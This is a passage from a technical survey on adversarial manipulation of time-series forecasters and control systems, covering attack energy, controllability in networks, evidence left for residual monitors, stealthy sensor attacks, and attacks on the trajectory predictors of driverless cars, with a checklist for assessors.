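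The "all predictions" pattern is hard to achieve for a different reason: the forecaster publishes nine forecasts at time 1, and all of them depend on a single state. The next-step forecast needs a state of 0.17 to hit its target and the two-step forecast needs −1.2, so the adversary must compromise. If pushes carried no penalty, the "last day" adversary could hit every target exactly, but the "all predictions" adversary could only reduce its objective (lower is better) from 57.57 to 27.8. No amount of effort could therefore remove most of the 33.85 that remains after the best attack. Publishing a whole curve gives a forecaster some protection if the adversary wants a curve with an implausible shape. An adversary who can choose targets that fit together can reach a much lower objective.

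Chen and Zhu also tried each attack on the other two patterns. The "tomorrow" attack came within 6% of the best cost on both. The "last day" attack had a cost of 3.85 on "tomorrow", against 0.64. For this forecaster at least, an assessor who doesn't know which forecasts the adversary wants can start with the "tomorrow" attack.

### Environments with many parts

A road network or a power grid has many parts, or *nodes*, each with its own number, and an adversary can usually push only a few of them. Each of these *access points* has its own column in the matrix $B$. With access this limited, controllability is no longer automatic. Duan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks*, give an example with four nodes in which the third and fourth receive influence only from the first. An adversary at the first node can move both, but only together, and so can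 change a forecast based on their average but not one based on their difference.

Nodes farther from the one the adversary pushes also take more energy to move. In an example by Pasqualetti and colleagues, each node in a chain takes half the value of the node before it, and the adversary can push only the first. Raising the first node by 1 takes an energy of 1, and the energy needed quadruples with each further link. In a chain of ten nodes, raising the last by 1 takes an energy of 262,144. If the forecaster uses the average of all ten, however, the adversary can raise that average by 1 with an energy of 75, almost entirely through the first few nodes.

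Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove a general limit for stable symmetric networks, in which any two nodes influence each other equally. Let $n$ be the number of nodes, $m$ the number of access points, and $\rho$ the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$, which is the share of the slowest-fading pattern that survives each step. Then there is some shift of length 1 that takes an energy of at least

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^{\,2(\lceil n/m\rceil - 1)}},$$

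where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 20 nodes and $\rho = 0.75$, this is about 24,500 with one access point, 78 with two and 2.5 with five. If the number of access points stays fixed as the network grows, the energy grows exponentially.

Forecasts of large networks are not necessarily safe, because the limit concerns the most difficult shift, which few adversaries need. Suppose that the 20 nodes form a ring, and each node's next value includes a quarter of its own current value and a quarter of each neighbour's, which gives the same $\rho$. The table compares the energy needed to raise the average of all the nodes by 1 with the limit for the hardest shift of the same size as raising every node by 1.

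| Access points | Hardest shift, at least | Average of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490,000 | 175 |
| 2 | 1,550 | 88 |
| 5 | 49 | 35 |

Doubling the number of access points only halves the average energy. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, found the same kind of gap when they varied how many of a network's nodes had to reach a prescribed state. In their three-node example, steering all the nodes took an energy of 382 and steering one took 66.3. In larger networks, the worst-case energy fell exponentially as they steered fewer nodes.

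Shortening an attack raises the energy it needs far more in a network than in a single series, because a push takes time to spread. In a 20-node network that Yan and colleagues simulated with one access point, the worst-case energy for short periods fell roughly as the 36th power of the time allowed, so halving an already short deadline would multiply that energy by about 70 billion.

### One-way influence

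The limit for symmetric networks is of little use for networks in which influence flows mainly one way. A matrix is *normal* if $AA^\top = A^\top A$. Symmetric matrices are normal, but the matrix of a one-way chain is not. For non-normal networks, the general bound of Pasqualetti and colleagues divides the guaranteed energy by a factor that depends on how nearly the eigenvectors of $A$ line up with each other, and this factor can be enormous.

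A stability check would not distinguish the ten-node chain, in which each node takes half the value of the node before it, from a version in which each node takes twice that value. All eigenvalues of both chains are zero, and in both a single disturbance has left the network after ten steps. In the doubling chain, however, a push of 1 at the first node arrives at the last as 512, so raising the last node by 1 takes an energy of 1/262,144. The same change in the halving chain takes almost 70 billion times as much energy. An adversary at the last node of either chain can't affect the other nodes.

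*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for rings, where suitably asymmetric links let one access point steer the whole ring with an energy that stays bounded however many nodes it has. To choose access points in such networks, Lindmark and Altafini compare how strongly each node excites the others with how strongly the others excite it. The best access points are the nodes for which the first is much larger than the second. A defender could use the same ranking to decide which nodes to guard, but it concerns steering the whole network, and a particular forecast may depend on only a small part of it.

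### Choosing where to push

For a particular forecast, there is a more direct ranking. Lindmark and Altafini show that the Gramians of separate access points add up. If $W^{(k)}$ is the Gramian for access point $k$ alone, the energy needed to shift the forecast by $D$ is

$$\frac{D^2}{\sum_k c^\top W^{(k)} c}.$$

An adversary limited to three access points should therefore choose the three with the largest $c^\top W^{(k)} c$. For keeping the forecast in place, the denominator is $\sum_k G_k^2$, where $G_k$ is the lasting effect on the forecast of a constant push of 1 at point $k$, so the adversary should choose the three points with the largest $G_k^2$. This choice is much easier than the problems most of the literature studies. Ballotta and colleagues explain that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even come close to finding the fewest access points from which one complete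 target state is reachable.

The addition rule assumes the adversary can push each point independently. If the same signal goes to every point, adding points may make the attack harder. Yan and colleagues found that connecting a common signal to an additional, highly connected node could drastically raise the worst-case energy.

Intuition about good positions is unreliable. In the ring of 20 nodes, two neighbouring access points can reach every state, but two opposite each other can't, because nodes that mirror each other across the line through the access points always move together. Ballotta and colleagues also report on a 2024 study of brain networks with 90 regions, in which one region was enough to control the network but the energy varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. Used alone, central regions did best, but they were less useful as part of a larger set because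 they mostly reach the same neighbours. A mixture of central and peripheral regions, about 10% of the total, needed roughly as little energy as pushing all 90.

An assessor should assume that the adversary has found the best access point. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience*, contrast attacks with random faults. In a large network of $n$ nodes held together by a single node, a random fault hits that node with probability $1/n$, while an attacker targets it deliberately. Averaging the energy over all possible access points would ignore the attacker's ability to choose among them.

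Some published scores need care for the same reason. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) rates the danger of an attack at a node by the trace of the Gramian, the sum of its diagonal entries. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) interprets the trace as average controllability over all directions. The trace suits a defender who wants to limit the total disturbance, but it can mislead when applied to a forecast because it includes nodes that the forecaster never uses. In the chain with links of one half, the trace is 1.33 whether the forecaster uses the first node, which is easy to move, or the tenth, which is practically impossible to move.

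### When push energy is the wrong price

Few adversaries have costs that grow with the square of a push, and a different cost function can change the best plan. If cost is proportional to the size of a push, the least-energy plan for reaching a deviation of 1 in the running example is wasteful, because its pushes add up to 1.5 while a single push at the last step uses only 1. In an unstable environment with $a = 1.1$ and ten steps, the cheapest plan is a single push of 0.42 at the first step. Even the size of a purchase may overstate the cost. A trader who buys gas to raise its price still owns the gas, and loses only the difference between the purchase price and the resale price.

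Fixed costs favour fewer pushes. If each push carries a fixed cost $K$ in addition to its energy, a deviation of 1 in the running example costs $K + 1$ with one push and $2K + 0.8$ with two, so the second push lowers the total cost only if $K$ is below 0.2. Ballotta and colleagues survey maximum hands-off control, a branch of control theory that minimises the time during which the inputs are active. This approach describes an adversary with fixed costs better than the LQR does.

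Legal risk may depend mainly on how many people or places an attack involves. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of components an adversary must compromise to indicate how likely an attack is. By that measure, an attack with an energy of 175 through one access point might be more likely than an attack with an energy of 35 through five.

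A hard limit on each push can make an attack impossible. If no push may exceed $U$ and $a$ is between 0 and 1, the largest lasting shift in the forecast is $U|G|$. With $U = 0.1$, the forecast in the running example can't move by more than 0.12. A shift of 0.3 is therefore impossible, even though the energy it would need, 0.0625 per step, looks modest. If the persistence were 0.95 with the same forecaster, the limit would be 1.2 and the adversary could shift the forecast by 0.3 in six steps.

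Energy also depends on the assessor's choice of time step. An environment that keeps half of a deviation over a day keeps 97% over an hour. Holding a deviation of 1 takes an energy of 0.25 a day with daily pushes but only 0.019 with hourly pushes, even though the hourly pushes add up to 0.68 a day instead of 0.5. The energy is lower because squaring many small pushes gives a smaller total than squaring one large push, not because the attack is thirteen times easier. Energies are therefore comparable only between calculations with the same time step.

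### A checklist for assessors

An assessor who has a model of the environment and the forecaster's weights can run the following checks. The last column applies them to the running example, with an adversary who wants the next-step forecast to be 0.3 too high. The check on the largest push comes early because its result alone can settle the question.

| Check | What to calculate | Sign of a cheap attack | Running example |
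|---|---|---|---|
| Can pushes move the forecast at all? | $c^\top W c$ | Well above zero | 0.48 |
| Is the largest possible push $U$ big enough? | $U\lvert G\rvert$ | Larger than $D$ | Only if $U$ is at least 0.25 |
| How long do deviations last? | $a$, or the eigenvalues and one-way links of $A$ | Near or above 1, or strong one-way amplification | 0.5 |
| What does one shifted forecast take? | $D^2/(c^\top W c)$ | Small beside the adversary's gain | 0.19 |
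| What does a lasting shift take? | $(D/G)^2$ per step | Small beside the gain per step | 0.0625 |
| How far ahead is the forecast? | Energy relative to a next-step forecast | Close to 1 | 60 for five steps |
| Do several targets fit together? | The state that each target needs | Nearly the same state | Only one target per step |
| Which access points matter? | $c^\top W^{(k)} c$ or $G_k^2$ for each | A high value at an unguarded point | One access point |
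| How does a push compare with chance? | Push divided by $\sigma$ | Below 1, subject to what a monitor tests | 2.5 |
| What does the adversary really pay for? | Money, occasions, places or people | Few occasions and a single place | One push at every step |

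## Working out what a monitor would notice

In a state attack the readings are true, so checking the sensors reveals nothing. A monitor can still check whether the environment moved in a way that its own dynamics and ordinary noise explain. The quantity to test is the *residual*, the difference between an observation and what a model expected. In the running example it is

$$r_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - (1 + 0.5x_t) = u_t + w_t.$$

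In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, the push enters the environment together with the noise, so the residual equals the push plus the noise. Without an attack, residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. A push shifts their average. The figures below for the running example and its variants are new calculations.

### Why the forecaster's own errors are a poor alarm

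A defender without a model of the environment may monitor the forecast errors, since they are already recorded. But an adversary who holds the state at 2.5 reverses the sign of the average error without changing its magnitude, so an alarm that tests only the magnitude goes off no more often than before.

Keeping the sign of the error helps, but a model that overestimates how much deviations persist still hides some or all of an attack. Suppose the monitor's model expects a deviation to shrink to a fraction $\hat a$ of its size at each step. If the adversary holds a deviation of $s$ in place, the average residual shifts by $(1-\hat a)s$. When $\hat a$ is the true value of 0.5, a deviation of 0.5 shifts the residual by 0.25, which is the full size of the adversary's push. With the forecaster's value of 0.6, the shift is 0.2. A monitor that compares each value with the one before has $\hat a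 = 1$, so its average residual doesn't shift at all once the state has reached the held deviation.

### How much evidence a push leaves

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the monitor must decide between no push and a push of $u$. A residual of $r$ multiplies the odds in favour of the push by $\exp[(ur - u^2/2)/\sigma^2]$. During an attack $r$ averages $u$, so the logarithm of that factor averages

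$$\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and measure it in *nats*, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Successive pushes add to it, so the total evidence is the push energy divided by $2\sigma^2$. Push energy therefore measures detectability as well as effort. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for nonlinear systems in continuous time, provided that the pushes enter where the noise does.

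The table applies the formula to constant pushes. Its last column gives the number of residuals the best possible test needs to raise false alarms only 1% of the time and miss only 1% of attacks. That test is given the size and start time of the push, so a real monitor would need more residuals.

| Size of push | Lasting shift in state | Lasting shift in forecast | Nats per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
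| 0.863 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 2,165 |

The steady LQR attack that lowers the forecast from 2.1 to nearly 1 uses a push of 0.863, which a monitor would easily notice. A single push of one standard deviation of the noise does not stand out, but repeated pushes of that size can keep the state only $\sigma/(1-a)$, or 0.2 here, from where it would otherwise be. A monitor that adds up residuals can still detect them within a few dozen steps.

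The LQR attack is so visible because its adversary faces only a small penalty for leaving evidence. A penalty of $\lambda u^2$ is equivalent to $2\lambda\sigma^2$ per nat of evidence, which is 0.0018 when $\lambda = 0.09$. With a penalty that small, the adversary would accept about 670 nats to remove a single miss of 1.1. $\lambda$ would have to be about 12 to reduce the adversary's constant push to 0.1. Patil and colleagues show the same trade-off between staying hidden and causing harm in a simulated vehicle that an attacker nudges toward an unsafe region. None of 100 runs without an attack ended there, some did under attack, and more did when the attacker put less weight on staying hidden.

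Dividing by the noise variance also removes most of the dependence on the time step. Holding a deviation of 1 took about a thirteenth as much push energy with hourly pushes as with daily ones, but the noise is also smaller over an hour than over a day. If the environment's long-run spread is the same in both descriptions, the evidence is 12.5 nats a day with daily pushes and readings, and 13.0 nats a day with hourly ones.

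For noise that isn't Gaussian, general inequalities link the KL divergence $D$ to a monitor's errors. Patil and colleagues note that the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss must add up to at least $1-\sqrt{D/2}$ and at least $\tfrac12 e^{-D}$. These limits can be loose. For one push of 0.25, the larger limit is 0.022, while the exact sum for Gaussian noise is 0.21. Patil and colleagues also warn that the KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

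### Random pushes, slow environments and old evidence

Push energy overstates the evidence when the adversary varies its pushes at random, because random pushes resemble extra noise. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, calculate how much an adversary can gain this way. Their adversary replaces the commands sent to a plant but doesn't tamper with the sensors, which makes this the closest established theory to state attacks. For a single series and 0.01 nats per step, under their formula, random pushes can raise the mean squared residual by 21%, while a constant push with the same evidence raises it by 2%. Random pushes help an adversary that just wants large errors, but they don't help it hold a forecast at a target, since pushes that average zero don't move the average forecast of a linear forecaster in a linear environment.

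When deviations persist, an attacker can use a smaller push, which is harder to detect. If deviations in the running example kept 95% of their size at each step, holding the forecast 0.3 too high would take a push of only 0.025 per step. Each step would then give the monitor 0.03 nats of evidence, and the best test would need 347 steps instead of 4. In this case the monitor should also check the level of the state, which would be 0.5 too high, or 1.6 of its usual standard deviations. A single reading of the level gives as much evidence as 39 residuals, but this check works only if the defender knows the normal level and the environment doesn't drift for reasons unrelated to an attack.

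In a nonlinear environment, an attack can produce all its evidence at one moment. Chen and Zhu's environment has two resting levels, and a single push of −1.4 moves the state from the basin of one to the basin of the other. The push produces 98 nats of evidence. No more accumulates afterward, because the state stays at the new level without further pushes and that level is also normal. A monitor that discards old residuals would find nothing wrong once it had discarded the residual from the push.

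Limiting evidence per step is therefore different from limiting total evidence. Bai and colleagues define stealth by the rate at which evidence accumulates. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, limit the total instead, pointing out that any positive rate may eventually expose the adversary. Suppose the adversary must keep the best monitor's detection rate within 50 percentage points of its false-alarm rate. With Gaussian noise and pushes fixed in advance, the adversary can leave at most 0.91 nats of evidence in total. In the running example, this allows a forecast shift of about 0.05 for ten steps, but only 0.005 for a thousand. If the persistence were exactly 1, the same evidence would allow one push of 0.135, and the state would stay shifted by that amount without further pushes.

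### When the readings are false

Most of the theory of hidden attacks concerns falsified sensors, and its best-known result looks alarming. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a linear system in which a Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy sensors, and an alarm tests the weighted squares of the residuals. The system is *perfectly attackable* if an attacker can make the estimation error as large as it likes while raising the probability of an alarm by no more than a small fixed amount. This is possible exactly when

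- the dynamics matrix $A$ has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more,
- every sensor that responds to a corresponding eigenvector $v$ is under the attacker's control, and
- the attacker's false readings can steer the estimation error to $v$.

Instability matters because a false offset doesn't show in the residual if it changes from step to step as the system's own deviations do. In a stable system such an offset fades, so to hold an offset of $s$ in a one-number system, the attacker must keep adding to it, which shifts the residual by $(1-a)s$ at each step. In an unstable system with $a = 1.1$, the offset grows unaided. An offset of 0.01 passes 1 after 49 steps, and only its first appearance shows in the residual. Meanwhile the controller acts on the false readings and fails to stabilize the real system.

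*The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (Sui, Mo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the condition on sensors with a system of two numbers, the second of which accumulates the first as position accumulates velocity. An attacker can make the error grow without limit and without being detected by falsifying the position reading, but not by falsifying only the velocity reading, because the unaltered position reading would soon contradict it.

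### What carries over when the readings are true

Nobody can tell a state attack from a measurement attack using the readings alone if both produce the same readings. In the running example, if the readings stay at 2.5, the forecasts are the same and the residual averages 0.25 whether the adversary pushed the environment or edited the data. Distinguishing the two requires outside information, such as a second sensor. Any result about how much evidence a series of readings contains therefore applies to both kinds of attack.

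Perfect attackability does not carry over to a monitor that receives true readings of the whole state, because it measures the gap between the estimate and the truth, and such readings leave no gap. Sui and colleagues prove a theorem that covers adversaries who falsify readings, inputs or both. The adversary can use its inputs to make the system unstable, so a system that starts out stable is not protected. But if the adversary controls no sensors, a perfect attack requires a growing pattern in the state to which no sensor responds. A monitor that reads the whole state rules this out, and the estimation error then stays below a fixed multiple of the shift in the residual.

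A monitor with partial coverage might miss such a pattern. This is harmless if the forecaster uses the same sensors, since a pattern they don't register can't change its forecast. It is dangerous if the monitor checks only some of the forecaster's inputs, or only its forecasts. A pattern that grows at the rate set by an unstable zero doesn't show up in the forecasts.

Bai and colleagues reach a similarly reassuring conclusion for systems without such hidden patterns. An attacker who leaves no statistical trace cannot worsen the estimates at all, and one who leaves a small trace can worsen them only a little. This holds for a state attack but doesn't rule out harm, because the adversary wants to change the world, and the estimate will accurately follow that change. Sui and colleagues show that a bounded estimation error implies a bounded change in the state, but their proof requires a controller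 that stabilises the system.

An environment like a market or a stretch of road may have no such controller. Without one, in the system with position and velocity, a single push of 0.1 to the velocity would show in only one residual and move the position 10 units over the next hundred steps. Noise of the same size in the velocity at every step would make the position wander by about 58 units anyway, so even the position would look normal. If an uncontrolled environment has an eigenvalue of 1 or more that pushes can excite, a state attacker can therefore move it without limit and leave little evidence. This resembles perfect attackability, but the attacker doesn't have to falsify any sensor readings.

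### Controllers that rely on learned perception

Khazraei and colleagues extend the theory of false readings to nonlinear systems in which a neural network extracts part of the state from camera images. Their standard example is a lane-keeping car. The attacker alters the images, and if necessary the other sensor data, to match those of a fictitious car in a slightly different position. The result holds against any anomaly detector.

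They give sufficient conditions for an attack to force the system into an unsafe region while the detector does little better than guess. A system is more vulnerable if it diverges quickly without control, because the real car then reaches danger sooner. It is also more vulnerable if its controller corrects errors quickly. The controller is steering the fictitious car, so the faster it brings that car back to normal, the sooner the false record looks like an ordinary drive. An attacker who knows the true state exactly can begin with an arbitrarily small falsification and come arbitrarily close to being undetectable. For linear plants, the attacker doesn't need an accurate estimate of the state.

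None of this helps a state attacker, because an uncompromised camera shows the real car. Imperfect perception still affects the monitor, however. The analysis assumes a known bound on the network's error only near the conditions it was trained on, and a state attack may move the environment away from them. Perception errors then enter the residual along with the noise.

Suppose the readings in the running example had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual's standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and a single residual under a push of 0.25 would give 1.4 nats instead of 3.1. Over a long attack, the figure would fall only to 2.5 nats per step, because each reading error enters two successive residuals with opposite signs and partly cancels. Noisy readings therefore mainly help brief attacks avoid detection.

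The Gaussian KL formula in that paper needs correcting before use. The printed version multiplies the two means, so it gives zero whenever the mean in normal operation is zero. The correct version uses half the squared difference between the means, divided by the variance.

### A forecaster trained against a detector

Robust forecasters are usually trained against an adversary that can make only changes of limited size. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, replace that limit with a detector. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a neural network whose layers update a hidden state using linear equations much like those of the environment. An encoder processes the recent values, and a decoder then generates its own future inputs, so the network can forecast as far ahead as required. Anand and Pappas prove that, under mild conditions, the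 decoder alone can reproduce the best linear predictor of an autoregressive series.

The adversary falsifies the forecaster's input, so this is an input attack. It knows the model and the detector, and it may make any change that doesn't raise the alarm rate. The defender chooses a forecaster first, expecting the worst attack of this kind. The size of the changes has no other limit, so if the encoder has unstable zeros, the adversary can in principle make very large changes while keeping the detector's statistic small.

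Anand and Pappas generated attacks by following the gradient of the forecast error and stopping at a detector's alarm threshold, then trained the forecaster further on the attacked inputs with the correct outcomes. They tested this on one customer's hourly electricity use, forecasting 12 hours from the previous 84. One detector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the data, and flagged whatever was reconstructed badly. Another tested the size of the forecast error. For comparison, they trained against attacks with an ordinary limit on the change to the input.

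| Adversary in training limited by | Size of attack | Mean absolute error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 634 | 225 | 0.354 |
| Size of forecast error | 236 | 108 | 0.457 |
| Size of input change | 397 | 154 | 0.388 |

The paper's main result, that error under attack was up to 10% lower, compares the first and last rows of the final column. The unrounded figures give 9%. This is the reduction in error per unit of attack. Total error was 46% higher because the autoencoder let through much larger attacks. Training against the other detector gave a worse ratio of error to attack size than the ordinary limit did. The detectors also differed in strictness, with the autoencoder raising four or five false alarms a month and the other raising two or three a year.

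Three further datasets allow a cleaner comparison, because there the attacks had the same size before and after training with the autoencoder.

| Data | Error before training: no attack | Under attack | Error after training: no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

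The error under attack fell by 3% to 16%. For river flow and births, this was because the forecaster had become more accurate overall. The error that the attack added to the river forecasts rose from 1.4 to 2.8. The forecaster became clearly more robust only on the traffic data, where the added error fell by 8%.

The detector that tests the size of the forecast error would be a bad choice for a state attack. It compares each value with the average of earlier forecasts for it. In the running example, the forecasts approach 2.25 as the horizon grows, which is midway between the states 2 and 2.5. So once the adversary has settled the state at 2.5, the error at every horizon is the same size as before the attack.

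### How instability and state dimension enter the bound

Anand and Pappas also derive how far a change to the input can move the forecasts. This part drops the detector and considers any change of total size 1, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. With one layer each in the encoder and decoder, and with the nonlinear parts replaced by the identity, the forecasts are a matrix $H$ times the inputs. The largest possible change in the forecasts is then exactly the largest singular value of $H$, written $\sigma_{\max}(H)$. To show what drives it, they bound it by

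$$\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\,\lVert H\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{\ell}\,\lVert H\rVert_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of past values, $h$ is the number of forecasts, and $\lVert H\rVert_1$ is the largest total change in the forecasts, ignoring signs, from changing one past value by 1. The entries of $H$ are

$$H_{ij} = c_d\,L^i s_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{m=0}^{\ell-1-j} A_d^{\,\ell-1-j-m}\,b_d\,c_e\,A_e^{m}\,b_e.$$

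The subscripts $e$ and $d$ mark the encoder and decoder. A change to input $j$ passes through powers of $A_e$ and $A_d$, and the vector $s_j$ is its effect on the decoder's hidden state at the end of the input window. This effect then passes through powers of $L = A_d + b_d k_d$, where $k_d$ predicts the decoder's next input, so $L$ describes the decoder when it takes its own predictions as inputs. The bound can grow exponentially with the length of the input window if $A_e$ or $A_d$ is unstable, and with the forecast horizon if $L$ is unstable.

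The forecaster in the running example depends on only one input. Changing that input by 1 changes twelve successive forecasts by 0.6, 0.36 and so on. The Euclidean norm of these changes is 0.75, and doubling the horizon barely increases it. With a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.6, the norm would be 7.1 for twelve forecasts and 23.5 for twenty-four. This sensitivity is a property of the forecaster, so it applies equally to state attacks, although a state attacker can produce only the changes that the environment's dynamics allow. With 84 inputs and 12 forecasts, the upper and lower bounds on the singular value differ by a factor of 32, so an assessor who has $H$ should compute the value directly.

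Another inequality contains the square root of the number of hidden state variables in the decoder, which suggests that larger decoders are more vulnerable. In tests on a noisy sine wave, however, the error rose by less than 2%, from 4.04 with two variables to 4.10 with three and 4.11 with six. The square root alone would allow a 73% rise between two variables and six.

The tests of instability are harder to interpret. The error rose with both the window and the horizon. But as printed, the encoder was stable when the window varied, with a largest eigenvalue between 0.87 and 0.93, and the decoder's loop was almost exactly at the boundary of stability when the horizon varied. The ranges would fit the theory better if the text had accidentally swapped the two experiments. Otherwise, the experiments hardly test the predicted exponential growth.

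### Attacks without the model

Anand and Pappas finally consider an adversary without access to the forecaster. Because Spacetime responds almost linearly to small changes, this adversary can estimate from data alone how large a change can be before the error-size detector flags it. Such attacks caused at least 33% more error than gradient attacks with a very small step size, and 3.8 times as much on the traffic data.

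The gradient attacks in that comparison were weak. On river flow, the error under the gradient attack was 8.89, lower than the same forecaster's error of 10.62 with no attack in the autoencoder test. On births, the error was practically unchanged. On the electricity data, the model-free attacks did about as well as gradient attacks with small to moderate steps. The comparison therefore shows that hiding the forecaster's weights gives limited protection, but it doesn't show that knowing them is useless. The model-free calculation also uses the true values that the forecaster is trying to predict, which an adversary acting in real time would have to replace with its own forecasts.

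## Assessing the motion predictors of driverless cars

A driverless car has to plan around vehicles that will have moved by the time it reaches them, so its software includes a trajectory predictor. The predictor, usually a neural network, uses the recent positions of each nearby road user to forecast its movement over the next few seconds. An adversary who drives one of the nearby vehicles is part of the predictor's environment. The adversary acts on the predictor by accelerating, braking and steering, within the limits of the vehicle's engine, brakes and tyres, and the driverless car's sensors measure these movements correctly.

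### What a small swerve does to a forecast

The state of the adversary's car consists of its position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, together with the earlier positions that the predictor uses. Most studies use the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tau\,v_t\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \tau\,v_t\sin\theta_t,$$
$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \tau\,a_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \tau\,\kappa_t v_t.$$

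Here $\tau$ is the length of a time step. The adversary chooses the acceleration $a_t$ and the curvature $\kappa_t$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. A change of speed or heading lasts until the driver reverses it.

The simplest predictor assumes that a car will keep its current velocity. If $y_t$ is the car's sideways position on a straight road, the forecast $h$ readings ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t + h\,(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

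Suppose readings arrive twice a second and the car drifts 0.3 m sideways between the last two. The forecast for six seconds ahead then puts the car another 3.6 m to the side, nearly the width of an urban lane. A driver could produce that drift and straighten up again with a sideways acceleration of less than 1 m/s², moving about 0.7 m sideways in total.

In the running example, distant forecasts are the hardest to move because the state's weight shrinks with every step ahead. Here they are the easiest to move, because the latest position has a weight of $1+h$ and the one before it $-h$. But the two weights always add up to 1, so a car that moves over by 0.3 m and stays there shifts the forecast by only 0.3 m. To keep up a false forecast of a lane change, the adversary has to keep drifting, and it soon changes lanes for real.

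### Altering the recorded path

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a recorded drive and shifts the recent positions of one car to make the forecast of its path as wrong as possible. No position may move by more than 1 m, so a car of normal width stays in its lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their means in the dataset. If the shifts break a limit, the method scales them all down until they comply.

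The tests covered three neural predictors and three datasets, two from city streets (Apolloscape and nuScenes) and one from highways (NGSIM). Averaged over ten combinations of predictor and data, the attack raised the average distance between forecast and actual positions by 167%, and the distance at the last forecast position by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, or half the width of a lane. A version of the attack that could only query the predictor worked about as well as one that used its gradients.

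Misleading the predictors for a sustained period was harder. On Apolloscape, the average sideways deviation was 2.49 m when the attack targeted a single forecast and 0.95 m when it targeted every forecast for three seconds. The constant-velocity predictor illustrates a possible reason. If the car must stay within 1 m of its original path, its sideways steps over six readings can total at most 2 m more than in the original drive. An attack on a single forecast can use all 2 m, but an attack on six forecasts must divide it among them.

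The adversary also has to plan without knowing how other road users will move. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the actual future movements of those road users with forecasts, the attack kept 95% of its effect, since the forecast for the target car depends largely on that car's own path.

A monitor might detect the unsteady driving. A simple test of how much a car's acceleration varies flagged 88% of the altered paths, but also 27% of normal ones. Almost every alarm would be false on real roads, where attacks would be rare.

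### Searching over acceleration and steering

Limits taken from a dataset can be too loose, because accelerations estimated from widely spaced positions are unreliable. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, note that the highest acceleration estimated from nuScenes is above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Their attack therefore searches over the driver's actions rather than the car's positions.

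The method first reconstructs the original drive. nuScenes gives only two positions a second, so the method looks for a sequence of actions (accelerations and curvatures) that takes a simulated car through all of them, with many small steps in between. It then changes these actions to increase the forecast error. The bicycle model that simulates the car is differentiable, so the chain rule links the forecast error to each position and each position to every earlier action. In each round, the method moves the actions slightly in the direction that raises the error, then clips them to the limits of a real vehicle. Penalties discourage collisions and departures of more than 1 m from the original path.

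Each candidate is a series of driving actions, so the attack can't change one recorded position without changing later ones. For instance, braking at 1 m/s² for half a second lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s, so the car falls a further 0.25 m behind at each later reading.

Cao and colleagues attacked two predictors, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a road map, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They report that the attack raised the prediction error by more than 50% on general measures and 37% on planning-aware ones, which give more weight to errors about road users whose movements matter most to the driverless car's plan. The increase varied with the measure and the predictor. The average error rose by 70% to 85% and its planning-aware version by 40% to 53%, but the final error of AgentFormer without a map rose by only 25%.

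When Cao and colleagues applied realistic vehicle limits to the earlier position search by Zhang and colleagues, the search raised the average error by at most about 3%. Scaling down a whole set of shifts until the worst one complies evidently leaves most of a real driver's freedom unused. Five licensed drivers also reviewed 50 of AdvDO's paths and, on average, judged that about two broke traffic rules.

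### Which future counts as the truth

Both 2022 attacks measure error as the distance between the forecast and the path in the original recording. But an adversary who has actually driven differently may no longer be able to follow that path. If the altered car is heading left and the model predicts that it will go left, the measure counts an error even though the prediction may be right.

AdvDO's results suggest how much this matters. When the attack had to leave the car's motion at the moment of the forecast fixed, so that the altered past joined the recorded future, the average error rose by only 15% to 32%. This constraint also gives the attack less freedom in the most influential part of the path, so not all of the difference is an artefact.

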